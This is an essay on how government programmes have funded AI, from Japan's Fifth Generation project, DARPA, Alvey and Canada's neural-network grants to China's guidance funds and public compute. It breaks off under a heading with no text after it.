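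Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project reached the lower end of its target range for speed. When Japan announced the project, the best logic-programming systems managed about 40,000 deductions a second. The project's final machine exceeded 100 million, at least 2,500 times as many, though each deduction involved slightly less work. David Warren gives these figures in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, one of several assessments that foreign experts wrote in 1992. He worked on logic programming himself and thought the project a considerable success, so his criticisms carry more weight than his praise.

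Warren's most damaging criticism concerned the hardware. By 1992 advanced commercial processors matched the project's smaller machines at running logic programs, and Warren thought that commercial parallel computers could come close to its large one. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, explained that general-purpose machines improve enough to cancel a specialised machine's advantage while engineers are still building it. The software also had problems, because the project's main language made programmers specify what should run in parallel and lacked the built-in search for solutions that Prolog, the standard logic language, provided.

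John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had noticed a bigger gap years earlier. He visited the project, asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, his own field, and was told that no one was. In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he doubted that the problem suited engineers on three-year loan from computer companies. He wrote that it needed scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule.

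In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced any technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was willing to give the software away, even to foreigners, according to the story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million. Bibel judged the economic impact up to then to be "probably close to zero" but thought it might become enormous. It never did, although the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

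Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that industrial competitiveness was never the goal, and that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit everyone. McCarthy was already describing the project in 1983 as an attempt to stop relying on imported science, so this explanation was not simply invented afterwards. It is a reasonable defence of the project as science. But if they are right, foreign governments spent large sums responding to a project that was not meant to make Japanese industry more competitive.

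### How fear of Japan released money in Washington

Much of the alarm in America came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that Japan was about to dominate a technology Americans had invented, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress. He also recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had long funded his own work, be part of the response.

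DARPA was by then preparing the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main scholarly history of the programme, describes how its founders, Robert Cooper and Robert Kahn, went to Japan to assess the threat and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. They still used the threat to argue for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper admitted later. The argument worked so well that when DARPA asked for $50 million for the first year, a senior congressional staff member urged it to spend substantially more.

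The American response was much bigger than the Japanese project that provoked it. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first three years at $295 million. Japan's project cost about 8 billion yen in its first three years, or a little over $30 million at the exchange rates of the time. American companies also formed a joint research venture, MCC, whose budget approached $70 million by 1985, and Congress relaxed antitrust law to protect such ventures.

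Competition with Japan was only one reason for the spending. The Reagan administration was expanding the defence budget, and DARPA's plan opens with military problems. One was a radar that lost all four aircraft it was tracking when they suddenly flew off in different directions. Engineers at home needed several days to reprogram it. But Roland and Shiman conclude that competition with Japan was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress, and the one Cooper and Kahn believed in least.

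### What Strategic Computing achieved

DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and systems to help commanders plan battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* shows how officials had these applications in mind when they set technical targets, such as understanding speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary in an office.

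DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before they could do what the plan had promised, but the navy got two useful planning systems. According to Roland and Shiman, the two technologies that had looked most promising, expert systems and computer vision, disappointed most, while speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their targets. Supporters say that a logistics program was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified all the programme's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman only report this claim, and it seems hard to verify.

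DARPA's hardware investments also went partly wrong. It bought special computers for American AI researchers to run Lisp, their favourite programming language, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. It also backed a start-up called Thinking Machines, which built massively parallel computers. These worked and found users, but programmers struggled with them, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most successful computers, foresaw the direction of computing that DARPA's planners missed. In 1984 he advised the Pentagon to promote powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving.

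America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those ten years. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with chip manufacturers, Microsoft, and the film and games business, which drove progress in computer graphics. The Japanese were on the wrong path anyway, as Cooper and Kahn had thought from the start. It is hard to argue that the United States led because of Strategic Computing.

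### Britain and Europe

Britain's programme was a more direct response to Japan's project. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) states that Japan's project led the government to set up the committee he chaired. The minister told Parliament that the computer industry had also asked for the inquiry (Hansard, 1983). A speaker in the House of Lords said that Japan's launch had "marked a new epoch in IT" (Hansard, 1984).

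The programme came from Margaret Thatcher's government, which believed in leaving industry to the market. Keliher's doctoral thesis on the programme, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), set out to explain why ministers who favoured competition and opposed picking winners would pay companies to collaborate in a chosen industry. Part of the answer must be a foreign threat, which, as in Washington, won over people who would normally have objected to the spending.

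The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that a committee had asked government and industry for $1.5 billion to continue Alvey's work, of which roughly $600 million or more would have been public money. In Hansard (1988), a minister conceded that Alvey had no follow-up and pointed instead to ESPRIT's second phase and a British programme of about £84 million over five years. The opposition complained that companies would get no help in applying what Alvey had produced.

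Brian Oakley, who ran the Alvey programme from 1983 to 1987, came to a similar view. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he credits the programme with bringing companies and universities together and training skilled people, but argues that support for research cannot build a high-technology industry by itself. Georghiou (2018), who was one of Alvey's evaluators, recounts in *To every thing there is a season* that the House of Lords committee on AI revisited the evaluation in 2018.

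ESPRIT grew out of the European Commission's concern about American as well as Japanese competition. The Commission had been seeking support from the Community's biggest electronics companies at about the time Japan announced its project. ESPRIT paid half the cost of joint research by companies from different countries. It lasted until the late 1990s, far longer than Alvey, but Europe's computer makers kept losing ground. In 1990, Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a participant in Alvey.

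### The public money behind neural networks

None of the four programmes focused mainly on neural networks, the method behind today's AI. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write the rules down. Even in 2002, Roland and Shiman mentioned neural networks only as a line of research that had faded before Strategic Computing ended.

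Governments paid for much of the early work on neural networks, mostly through ordinary research grants. Funding agencies and their supporters have an interest in claiming credit, so the acknowledgements in the original papers are a better guide than their accounts. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, names the US Office of Naval Research as its sponsor. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. They thanked the same naval office and a private foundation. A German public grant supported the 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a network design that later became standard for speech and translation. Yann LeCun developed his image-recognition networks at a company laboratory, AT&T's Bell Laboratories, using handwritten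 postcodes that the US Postal Service supplied.

Canada became involved when most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian research charity with government and private funding, to start a programme on neural computation, according to CIFAR (2024). CIFAR's *Our Story* credits its fellows with a central role in what followed. Hinton's 2006 paper on training networks with many layers, which helped revive the field, mentions his CIFAR fellowship but also acknowledges Canada's science and engineering research council, other public funders and a British charity, the Gatsby Foundation.

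CIFAR's accounts of its own history need some care. CIFAR's *40 Years* places Hinton in the first group of researchers in a programme that began in 1983, but Hinton told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987, partly because it had offered him a fellowship. The figures in circulation for the 2004 programme's budget differ tenfold and are unsourced, so they are too unreliable for calculating a return on the money.

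Researchers also needed data. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which a generation of them tested their programs, came from samples gathered by the US government's standards institute. The role of public funding is less clear for ImageNet, the collection of millions of labelled photographs that made the superiority of neural networks obvious. The 2009 paper that introduced it acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant to one author, Kai Li, and grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. A 2017 history of the project in Quartz reported that its leader, Fei-Fei Li, had won none of the federal grants she applied for. ImageNet was therefore only partly a product of public funding, though it organised its pictures with WordNet, a dictionary database that American agencies had supported for years.

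In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the annual ImageNet contest with a network they had trained on two graphics chips. The network got 15.3 percent of the test images wrong, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The students were at a public university, but the chips came from Nvidia, which had designed them for video games.

The transformer drew on publicly funded research, although it was developed by a team at Google in 2017 and no government commissioned it. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and in their paper they acknowledged Canadian public funders for money and computing time. Google's contribution was still large, because its researchers removed most of the older components and showed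 that attention could work without them. They also had the chips to test the idea on a scale that few universities could afford.

### The driving contests

When DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004, it offered a prize instead of choosing contractors. The team whose vehicle covered a 142-mile desert course fastest without a driver would win $1 million. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. A year later DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford University's in first place. In 2007 it moved the contest to mock city streets with traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University won.

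The contests paid out $5.5 million in prizes, far less than Strategic Computing's $1 billion, but the prizes were only part of the cost. DARPA also gave some of the 2007 teams up to $1 million each, and car companies and universities paid many of the other costs. The teams drew on earlier public research too, including some that had looked like a failure in 1993 but was useful by 2007. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, when Strategic Computing funded its NavLab, and it kept going after DARPA cancelled the more ambitious military vehicle.

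Google then hired engineers from both winning universities, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and in 2009 started the self-driving project that became Waymo. Here public money seems to have mattered for national position, since it brought together people whom an American company could hire. But before the cars could carry paying passengers, Google and later investors had to spend far more than DARPA had.

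### Canada's ideas and America's industry

Canadian grants supported much of the research that today's leading AI models build on, but none of those models is Canadian. After winning the ImageNet contest, Hinton and his students formed a company, which Google bought in 2013. Sutskever, one of the students, later helped to found OpenAI in San Francisco. Google also bought a British company, London-based DeepMind, in 2014.

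Canadian public money partly achieved what its supporters hoped. It attracted Hinton from the United States and helped keep a small group of researchers working on an unpopular idea. But the researchers published results that anyone could use, and rich companies could get their expertise most cheaply by hiring them. The companies with the most chips, data and customers were American, and a bigger research budget in Toronto would have produced more ideas without changing that.

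Whether this was a bad bargain depends on what Canada wanted. CIFAR says its programme helped maintain Canada's leadership in AI, which is a fair description of the country's standing in research. Foreign companies also opened laboratories in Toronto and Montreal to be near the researchers. The policy did not make Canada the country that builds the leading models, though hardly anyone in 2004 would have thought that was its purpose.

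### Why some programmes paid off

In the most disappointing programmes, planners decided in advance what the technology would look like. Strategic Computing's self-driving vehicle depended on vision software, which depended on new computers, which depended on new chips, and all of these had to arrive on schedule. Roland and Shiman contrast this with the Apollo spacecraft, whose parts either existed or were within reach. They conclude that in basic research, a government does better to support a broad range of work and let others combine it. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, adds a more discouraging explanation, that it was too early for many of the goals, in which case better management would not have achieved them.

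McCarthy wanted governments to fund researchers' own proposals. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of 1983 were based on an approach that had been refused government support in 1960. Funding many small proposals doesn't require officials to know which one is right. The driving contests had the same advantage, because DARPA chose the goal but left the methods to the teams.

Patience matters too, and MITI supported the Fifth Generation project for eleven years. But according to the Times story that Watkins reproduces, this persistence became a liability once the computer industry had changed direction. Warren blamed a plan that fixed the phases, milestones and hardware in advance and left little room to change course. The researchers who revived neural networks also spent decades on one idea, but they could change their methods whenever they found something that worked better.

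This comparison is biased towards successes, since we now know that neural networks worked. Governments have also patiently supported many researchers whose ideas failed, and few people write histories of those. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail. A government that copies Canada's approach should expect to fund many ideas that are unpopular for good reason.

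Finally, someone has to want to use the results. One outside evaluator, in *Report on FGCS Project*, could not tell whether MITI had ever made enough effort to win the computer manufacturers' real support. Having suitable companies nearby isn't always enough either. In 1995, after years of publicly funded European research in which the large carmakers took part, a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself most of the way from Bavaria to Denmark. The carmakers used some of the research in driver aids for the cars they already sold, but Google, which had never made a car, was the company that went on to build a driverless taxi.

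## The Chinese state as investor and customer

The computing programmes of the 1980s mostly paid for research and relied on companies to turn it into products. China's government also pays for research, but much of its support for AI goes directly to companies. State-backed funds buy shares in them, and police forces and other public bodies buy their products. It is hard to tell how much this has strengthened Chinese AI, partly because DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI companies, took no outside money until 2026.

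### From subsidies to shareholdings

Chinese cities used to attract companies with cash grants and tax rebates, often competing for the same industries. The central government began to restrict these incentives in 2014. After 2020 the property market slumped, and local governments lost much of the land-sale income that had paid for industrial support.

In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the American think tank RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) added up the subsidies that 5,377 listed companies reported. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion (about $25 billion) in 2025. Listed companies account for only about 9 percent of China's economic output, so the national total is much larger, and small start-ups may have fared differently.

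Other kinds of support have grown. Companies can deduct twice their research spending from their taxable income. RAND reports that China's research tax relief amounted to a subsidy of more than 32 percent in 2023, compared with 3 percent in the United States.

The government also issues mandates, which cost its own budget little. State agencies must buy computers and software that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which steers them away from foreign products. Central government rules issued in September 2025 also give domestic goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts, so a domestic bid of 100 yuan can compete with a foreign bid of 80. If the domestic product is worse or more expensive, the buyer bears the loss, which does not appear in any AI budget.

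Finally, the state invests, mainly through government guidance funds. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. In May 2025 a vice-minister of science described the shift toward investing as a move from a "fiscal mindset" to a "financial mindset". Unlike a grant, an investment might return a city's money with a profit.

### How a guidance fund works

To set up a guidance fund, a national, provincial or city government first chooses priority industries and sets a fundraising target. It puts in some money from taxes and land sales and looks for partners to supply the rest. Officials call the partners' money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned companies and banks. In 2016, national auditors found that private investors had supplied only 15 percent of the money raised by a sample of 235 funds, according to Wei, Ang and Jia in *The Promise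 and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*.

In an ordinary venture capital fund, a general partner chooses the investments, while the limited partners provide most of the money and stay out of the decisions. Descriptions of the Chinese funds differ on who the general partner is. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a government agency with a veto, while RAND describes professional managers who run the fund from day to day. Practice probably varies. Under official rules, governments should leave investment decisions to the market, but in a survey that Wei and colleagues cite, government departments had the final say in 29 percent of funds and sat on the investment committee in 25 percent.

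Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of government funds' investment, by value, went into other funds rather than directly into companies, and some of those funds invested in further funds. Private firms often manage the last funds in the chain, so a company may receive state money without any official having chosen it.

The money usually comes with local conditions. A city that pays for a fund wants jobs and tax revenue in return, so the fund often has to invest within the city or province. Officials also commonly make companies bring some business back to the area. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, based partly on interviews with Chinese investors, reports that companies often meet these demands with quick local projects at the expense of longer-term plans. Officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Their successors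 tend to neglect the old funds and start new ones.

These conditions deter the best private investors, who can raise money elsewhere. Local governments also expect private partners to invest two or three times as much as the state. The weaker investment firms are the most eager to take part, but they have the most trouble raising that money.

State funds are also less willing to lose money than their supporters suggest. Investors in China often use a redemption clause, which makes a company buy back its shares if it misses a target. This makes the investment close to a loan, with a share of the profits if the company does well. Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for a tenth of a start-up that promises to list on a stock exchange within five years. If the start-up misses the deadline, it must repay the fund with interest, which at 8 percent a year brings the total to about 147 million yuan.

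More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals have such a clause, according to Wang, and in about two-thirds of those the founder is personally liable. Founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors. RAND reports that more than half of local guidance funds have used similar terms. They do so partly because officials fear being accused of losing state assets, especially since Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign.

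Investors normally profit when a company lists on an exchange or a buyer acquires it. Many funds expect this within six or seven years, though RAND notes that companies developing difficult technology often need 12 to 15. As listing has become harder, funds have turned to redemption clauses to recover their money.

The central government has noticed these problems. Under its guidelines from January 2025, officials should not judge a fund by a single failed project or bad year, and managers who followed the rules can escape blame for losses. Rules from January 2026 add lists of permitted and forbidden investments and an annual evaluation that can lead to warning letters or lower management fees. It is too early to know whether the newer rules work, and the annual evaluation could easily revive the caution that the 2025 guidelines were meant to reduce.

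The funds' record up to 2021 was poor. Wei and colleagues found that only 26 percent of the 1,849 funds had reached their target size and only 34 percent had made any investment. Their database may miss some investments, so the true figures could be higher. The first phase of the national chip fund did well, reporting a 125 percent return over five years. But in 2022, investigators accused its senior managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured companies.

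### What the $912 billion covers

Estimates of the funds' size differ mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.52 trillion | Fundraising targets of 1,849 funds, 2021 | Wei and colleagues |
| $1.1 trillion | Capital committed to 2,178 funds, including infrastructure, 2024 | Wang |
| $912 billion | Total capital of 1,863 funds in all industries, mid-2023 | Beraja and colleagues |
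| $184 billion | Investment traced to AI firms, 2000–2023 | Beraja and colleagues |

AI firms received only about a fifth of the $912 billion, or $184 billion, though the whole sum is sometimes mistaken for AI spending. Even the smaller figure depends on a generous definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in China's company register for terms such as "machine learning", but also "automation" and "big data". They found 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received state investment. China's industry ministry counted just over 6,600 AI firms in the whole country in mid-2026, so by its definition many of the 9,623 are not AI firms. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study from a Stanford research centre, mistakenly says that the AI money went to all 1.4 million.

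### Weaker firms that grew faster

Beraja and colleagues compared the government funds with private venture capital and found three main differences. First, private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, even more than AI firms do, while government funds are spread more evenly and are over-represented in poorer provinces. The researchers think this wider spread helps entrepreneurs who cannot easily move to Beijing or Shanghai because of China's restrictions on internal migration. That seems plausible, but government funds also have to invest locally whether or not a province has good companies, and many inland funds struggled to find any.

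Government funds also chose firms with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average firm with private backing had produced three times as much software as the average firm with government backing. Yet by the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software output by about 500 percent, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

Percentage growth overstates the gains of firms that start small. A firm that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400 percent but adds more than twice as many programs. In the study, the privately backed firms still had the higher total output at the end. The number of programs is also a poor measure of their quality.

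About 71 percent of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment got the government investment first, which suggests that private investors treat it as a good sign. They were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen a firm directly than when the money had come through another fund, and the difference was largest for firms with little software to show. If they cared only about the extra cash, the route should have mattered less.

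The 71 percent excludes firms with no private venture investment, which made up 5,508 of the 9,623 firms with government money. When these firms are included, private money followed in only about a third of the firms that the state funded first. Some of the others may have been too young to have attracted private investment yet.

None of this shows that the state's money caused the growth. Fund managers try to choose firms that are about to grow, and they know things about those firms that don't appear in a database. Beraja and colleagues found that firms funded from their home region had similar records to other funded firms beforehand but produced more software afterwards, and they interpret this as evidence of good selection. But the better the funds are at choosing, the more of the growth would have happened without them. Private investors might have found the same firms a year later.

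Government backing can also bring contracts, permits and political protection, any of which could attract private investors even if a firm's technology is mediocre. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that corruption may play some part, but they think the firms' growth makes it unlikely to be the main explanation. They call their results descriptive and say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

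### What happened when cities lost their subsidies

A newer study, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), comes closer to isolating cause and effect. It uses the 2014 reform of China's budget law, which made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. Cities that had relied most on subsidies had the most to replace, so the study compares them with cities that had relied on subsidies less, before and after the reform.

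The two groups had been following similar paths before 2014. Afterwards, in cities where earlier subsidies had been 1 percent higher, government venture investments rose by 0.38 percent more and private ones by 0.35 percent more. Government investment seems to have attracted private investment, even in deals where the state was not a co-investor. Fewer new firms started in the affected cities, but those that did had more capital, and later patents cited the cities' inventions more often. The number of patents granted also rose, but that result disappears once the analysis allows for different trends across provinces.

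However, the reform led cities both to invest more and to pay fewer subsidies, and private investors may have responded to either change. The subsidy cuts alone could have deterred weak new firms, even without venture capital. The study also covers every industry and has no separate estimate for AI. Its most useful finding is that buying shares seems to work better than giving out subsidies, but this doesn't show that buying shares is worth the money.

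Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds tend to invest in older and larger firms than private funds do. This is compatible with the finding that they choose weaker firms, because an established manufacturer that has added some automation may have plenty of capital but hardly any AI software.

### Police contracts and the data that came with them

The state is also a large customer. Beraja and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government buys $5.6 billion of AI a year, about seven times the $810 million that US agencies committed to AI contracts in 2024, though the two figures come from different methods.

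A government contract can give an AI company valuable data as well as money. Facial-recognition programs learn from large numbers of images, and Chinese police forces have far more video of people in public places than any company could collect. A company that works for the police can train its software on that video, then use what it has learned in products for other customers, such as shops or banks.

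Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens. They collected police contracts across China's facial-recognition industry and used each local police force's capacity to collect surveillance video to estimate how much data came with its contracts. They compared firms that won data-rich contracts with firms whose contracts offered less data. Their triple-differences method adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences to remove trends that would have separated the groups anyway.

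Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that they also produced more software for government use. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the venture capital study, because both groups of firms had won police contracts. The income and prestige of a contract could explain the difference only if they were greater where the police had more cameras. That is possible, since a force with many cameras may also have a bigger budget and more demanding requirements.

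The researchers argue in a summary for VoxChina that this access to state data contributed to China's lead in AI. The argument is convincing for facial recognition but harder to extend to today's frontier models, which learn largely from text and code that companies can collect without police help. Government data might still matter in fields such as medicine, where the state holds records that nobody else has.

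Software counts leave out the harm that comes with this benefit. The police collected this video to watch people, most of whom had no say in it. In the 2021 version's economic model, a surveillance state's demand for AI can raise growth by accident, but it also draws talent and money away from other work and infringes civil liberties. The case for sharing government data is strongest when the data have many uses and people have little reason to worry about their privacy, but street surveillance clearly gives them reason to worry.

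### The national AI fund

In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, two Chinese ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund. According to Wang, the fund was meant to support early-stage companies across the industry, from chips and data to robots and self-driving cars.

The direct investments that the 60 billion yuan national AI fund has disclosed so far went to companies that were already successful, though it may have backed younger ones through other funds. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), a Chinese business news report from October, lists three investments, all in leading AI model companies. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, which makes video-generation models. It also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, at $35 billion.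 The two known amounts add up to about 4 percent of the fund.

DeepSeek hardly needed the national fund's money. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The national fund had at one point planned to lead the round but contributed about $150 million, or 2 percent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

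China's national fund got unusual terms when it invested in DeepSeek. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The national fund bought its shares directly and kept its votes. Its stake is only about 0.3 percent at the valuation Caixin gives, so those votes count for little. But the state has gained influence from small stakes before. RAND describes "golden shares" of 1 or 2 percent in companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which come with board seats and veto powers. Nobody has reported a veto at DeepSeek, but the fund's investment makes more sense as a way to gain influence over the company than as a way to finance it.

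State money probably matters more to less famous companies. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. New Chinese rules also cut off much of the domestic private funding. By 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new money from limited partners, according to Wang. By then the state was mostly replacing private investors who had already left, which is neither crowding in nor crowding out in the usual sense.

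### What DeepSeek owes the state

DeepSeek is the strongest argument against crediting guidance funds for Chinese AI. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang, which was using AI for nearly all its trading strategies by the end of 2017. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026, both before it took outside investment. The national AI fund was created only as R1 was coming out.

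Other companies had state help much earlier. Zhipu AI, one of DeepSeek's rivals, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors including a state-backed fund in Hangzhou, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which cites Reuters. Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province. DeepSeek is also based in Hangzhou but could develop its models without promising the city anything.

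Private and state money have since become harder to tell apart. In October 2026, DeepSeek raised about another 100 billion yuan, double its original target. The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the biggest investors, and Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* notes that many of the others had backing from the state or large corporations. CATL had once received money from guidance funds. But DeepSeek had built its reputation before it raised this money, and it still has far less to spend than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have each raised more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic, OpenAI*.

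The state's earlier contribution to DeepSeek was Liang's education. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University, a public university, and began using machine learning for automated trading as a graduate student there, according to *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The government also pays to keep and attract scientists. One national programme gives leading young researchers about 4 million yuan over five years, and another offers 1 to 3 million yuan to people with doctorates who return from abroad.

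Education may help explain why China has several strong AI companies while most countries have none, but it can't explain why DeepSeek did better than its Chinese competitors, which hire from the same universities. Liang stayed where he had trained, unlike the Canadian-funded researchers whom American companies hired, and his profitable hedge fund paid for the work. The public spending that helped him went to general education, long before anyone was planning for large language models. A guidance fund would have been a poor substitute for either the university or the hedge fund.

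### Bubble or industrial policy

Many Chinese investors think AI has become a bubble. One told Wang it resembled a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drumbeat stops, and whoever is holding it loses. Company valuations have risen faster than revenues. More than 150 humanoid robot makers appeared within two years of a government announcement favouring the technology. Many data centres run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

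About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or left the register in the past two years, but this is weak evidence for a bubble and equally weak evidence that the state is ruthlessly selecting winners. The figure must rest on a much broader definition of an AI company than the industry ministry's, which covers only about 6,600 firms. If it is close to the definition that gave Beraja and colleagues 1.4 million firms, about 6 percent closed in two years, which would be unremarkable for small companies.

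Wang argues that Chinese industrial policy largely explains what looks like a bubble. When the central government names a priority, local funds and private investors rush to invest in it. Many lose money, but the competition lowers prices, spreads the technology and leaves a few companies that can compete abroad. About 500 electric-car ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. In 2025 one of the survivors, BYD, overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars.

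Wang sees the same pattern starting in AI. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and the price war between them cut the cost of using a model by more than 90 percent. In February 2026, Chinese models handled more traffic on OpenRouter than American ones for the first time.

Investors and Wang could both be right, because investors worry about their returns while Wang is interested in whether China gets a strong industry. But even if Wang is right, the state's money may not have produced that industry. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which all took part in the price war, had large revenues of their own. DeepSeek, which pushed prices down further, had no outside investors for most of that time. The national AI fund came about eight months after the price war began.

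The waste is also probably unintended. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the government has tightened approval for new data centres. Wang reports that many observers doubt the government will do much more, because cheap AI helps the technology spread. This suggests that the government tolerates the waste for its side effects but did not plan it.

The comparison with electric cars is also weak on revenue. BYD gets paid for every car it exports, but many of the Chinese models popular abroad are open-weight, so foreign companies can run them without paying the developer. China could supply much of the AI the world uses while its investors, including the state, earn little from it.

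## Public compute and national models

Every AI developer needs chips, even DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until 2026. Compute has become the main cost of building frontier models, so governments that want to influence who leads have started to buy it. Many now run computing centres for researchers and start-ups, and a few have paid for a national model.

### Why frontier models need so much compute

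A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, and adjusting its parameters after each mistake. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute. Developers kept scaling up because bigger models were predictably better. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chips have improved far more slowly, so developers need many more of them.

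In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, with roughly half going to serving users and half to research and training.

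OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, mostly from larger technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is about three times what they spent in 2024, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. But much of the hardware runs advertising, search and other companies' software. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute.

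Governments once had a much larger share of AI computing capacity. In Epoch AI's records, the private sector's share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, though the exact shares are uncertain because the records cover only some of the world's machines. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for governments and universities. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that five American companies (the four above and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI compute by the end of 2025.

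The private boom could slow, but even a severe cut would leave private spending far above public spending. The same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large AI data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months.

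### What Europe and Britain have bought

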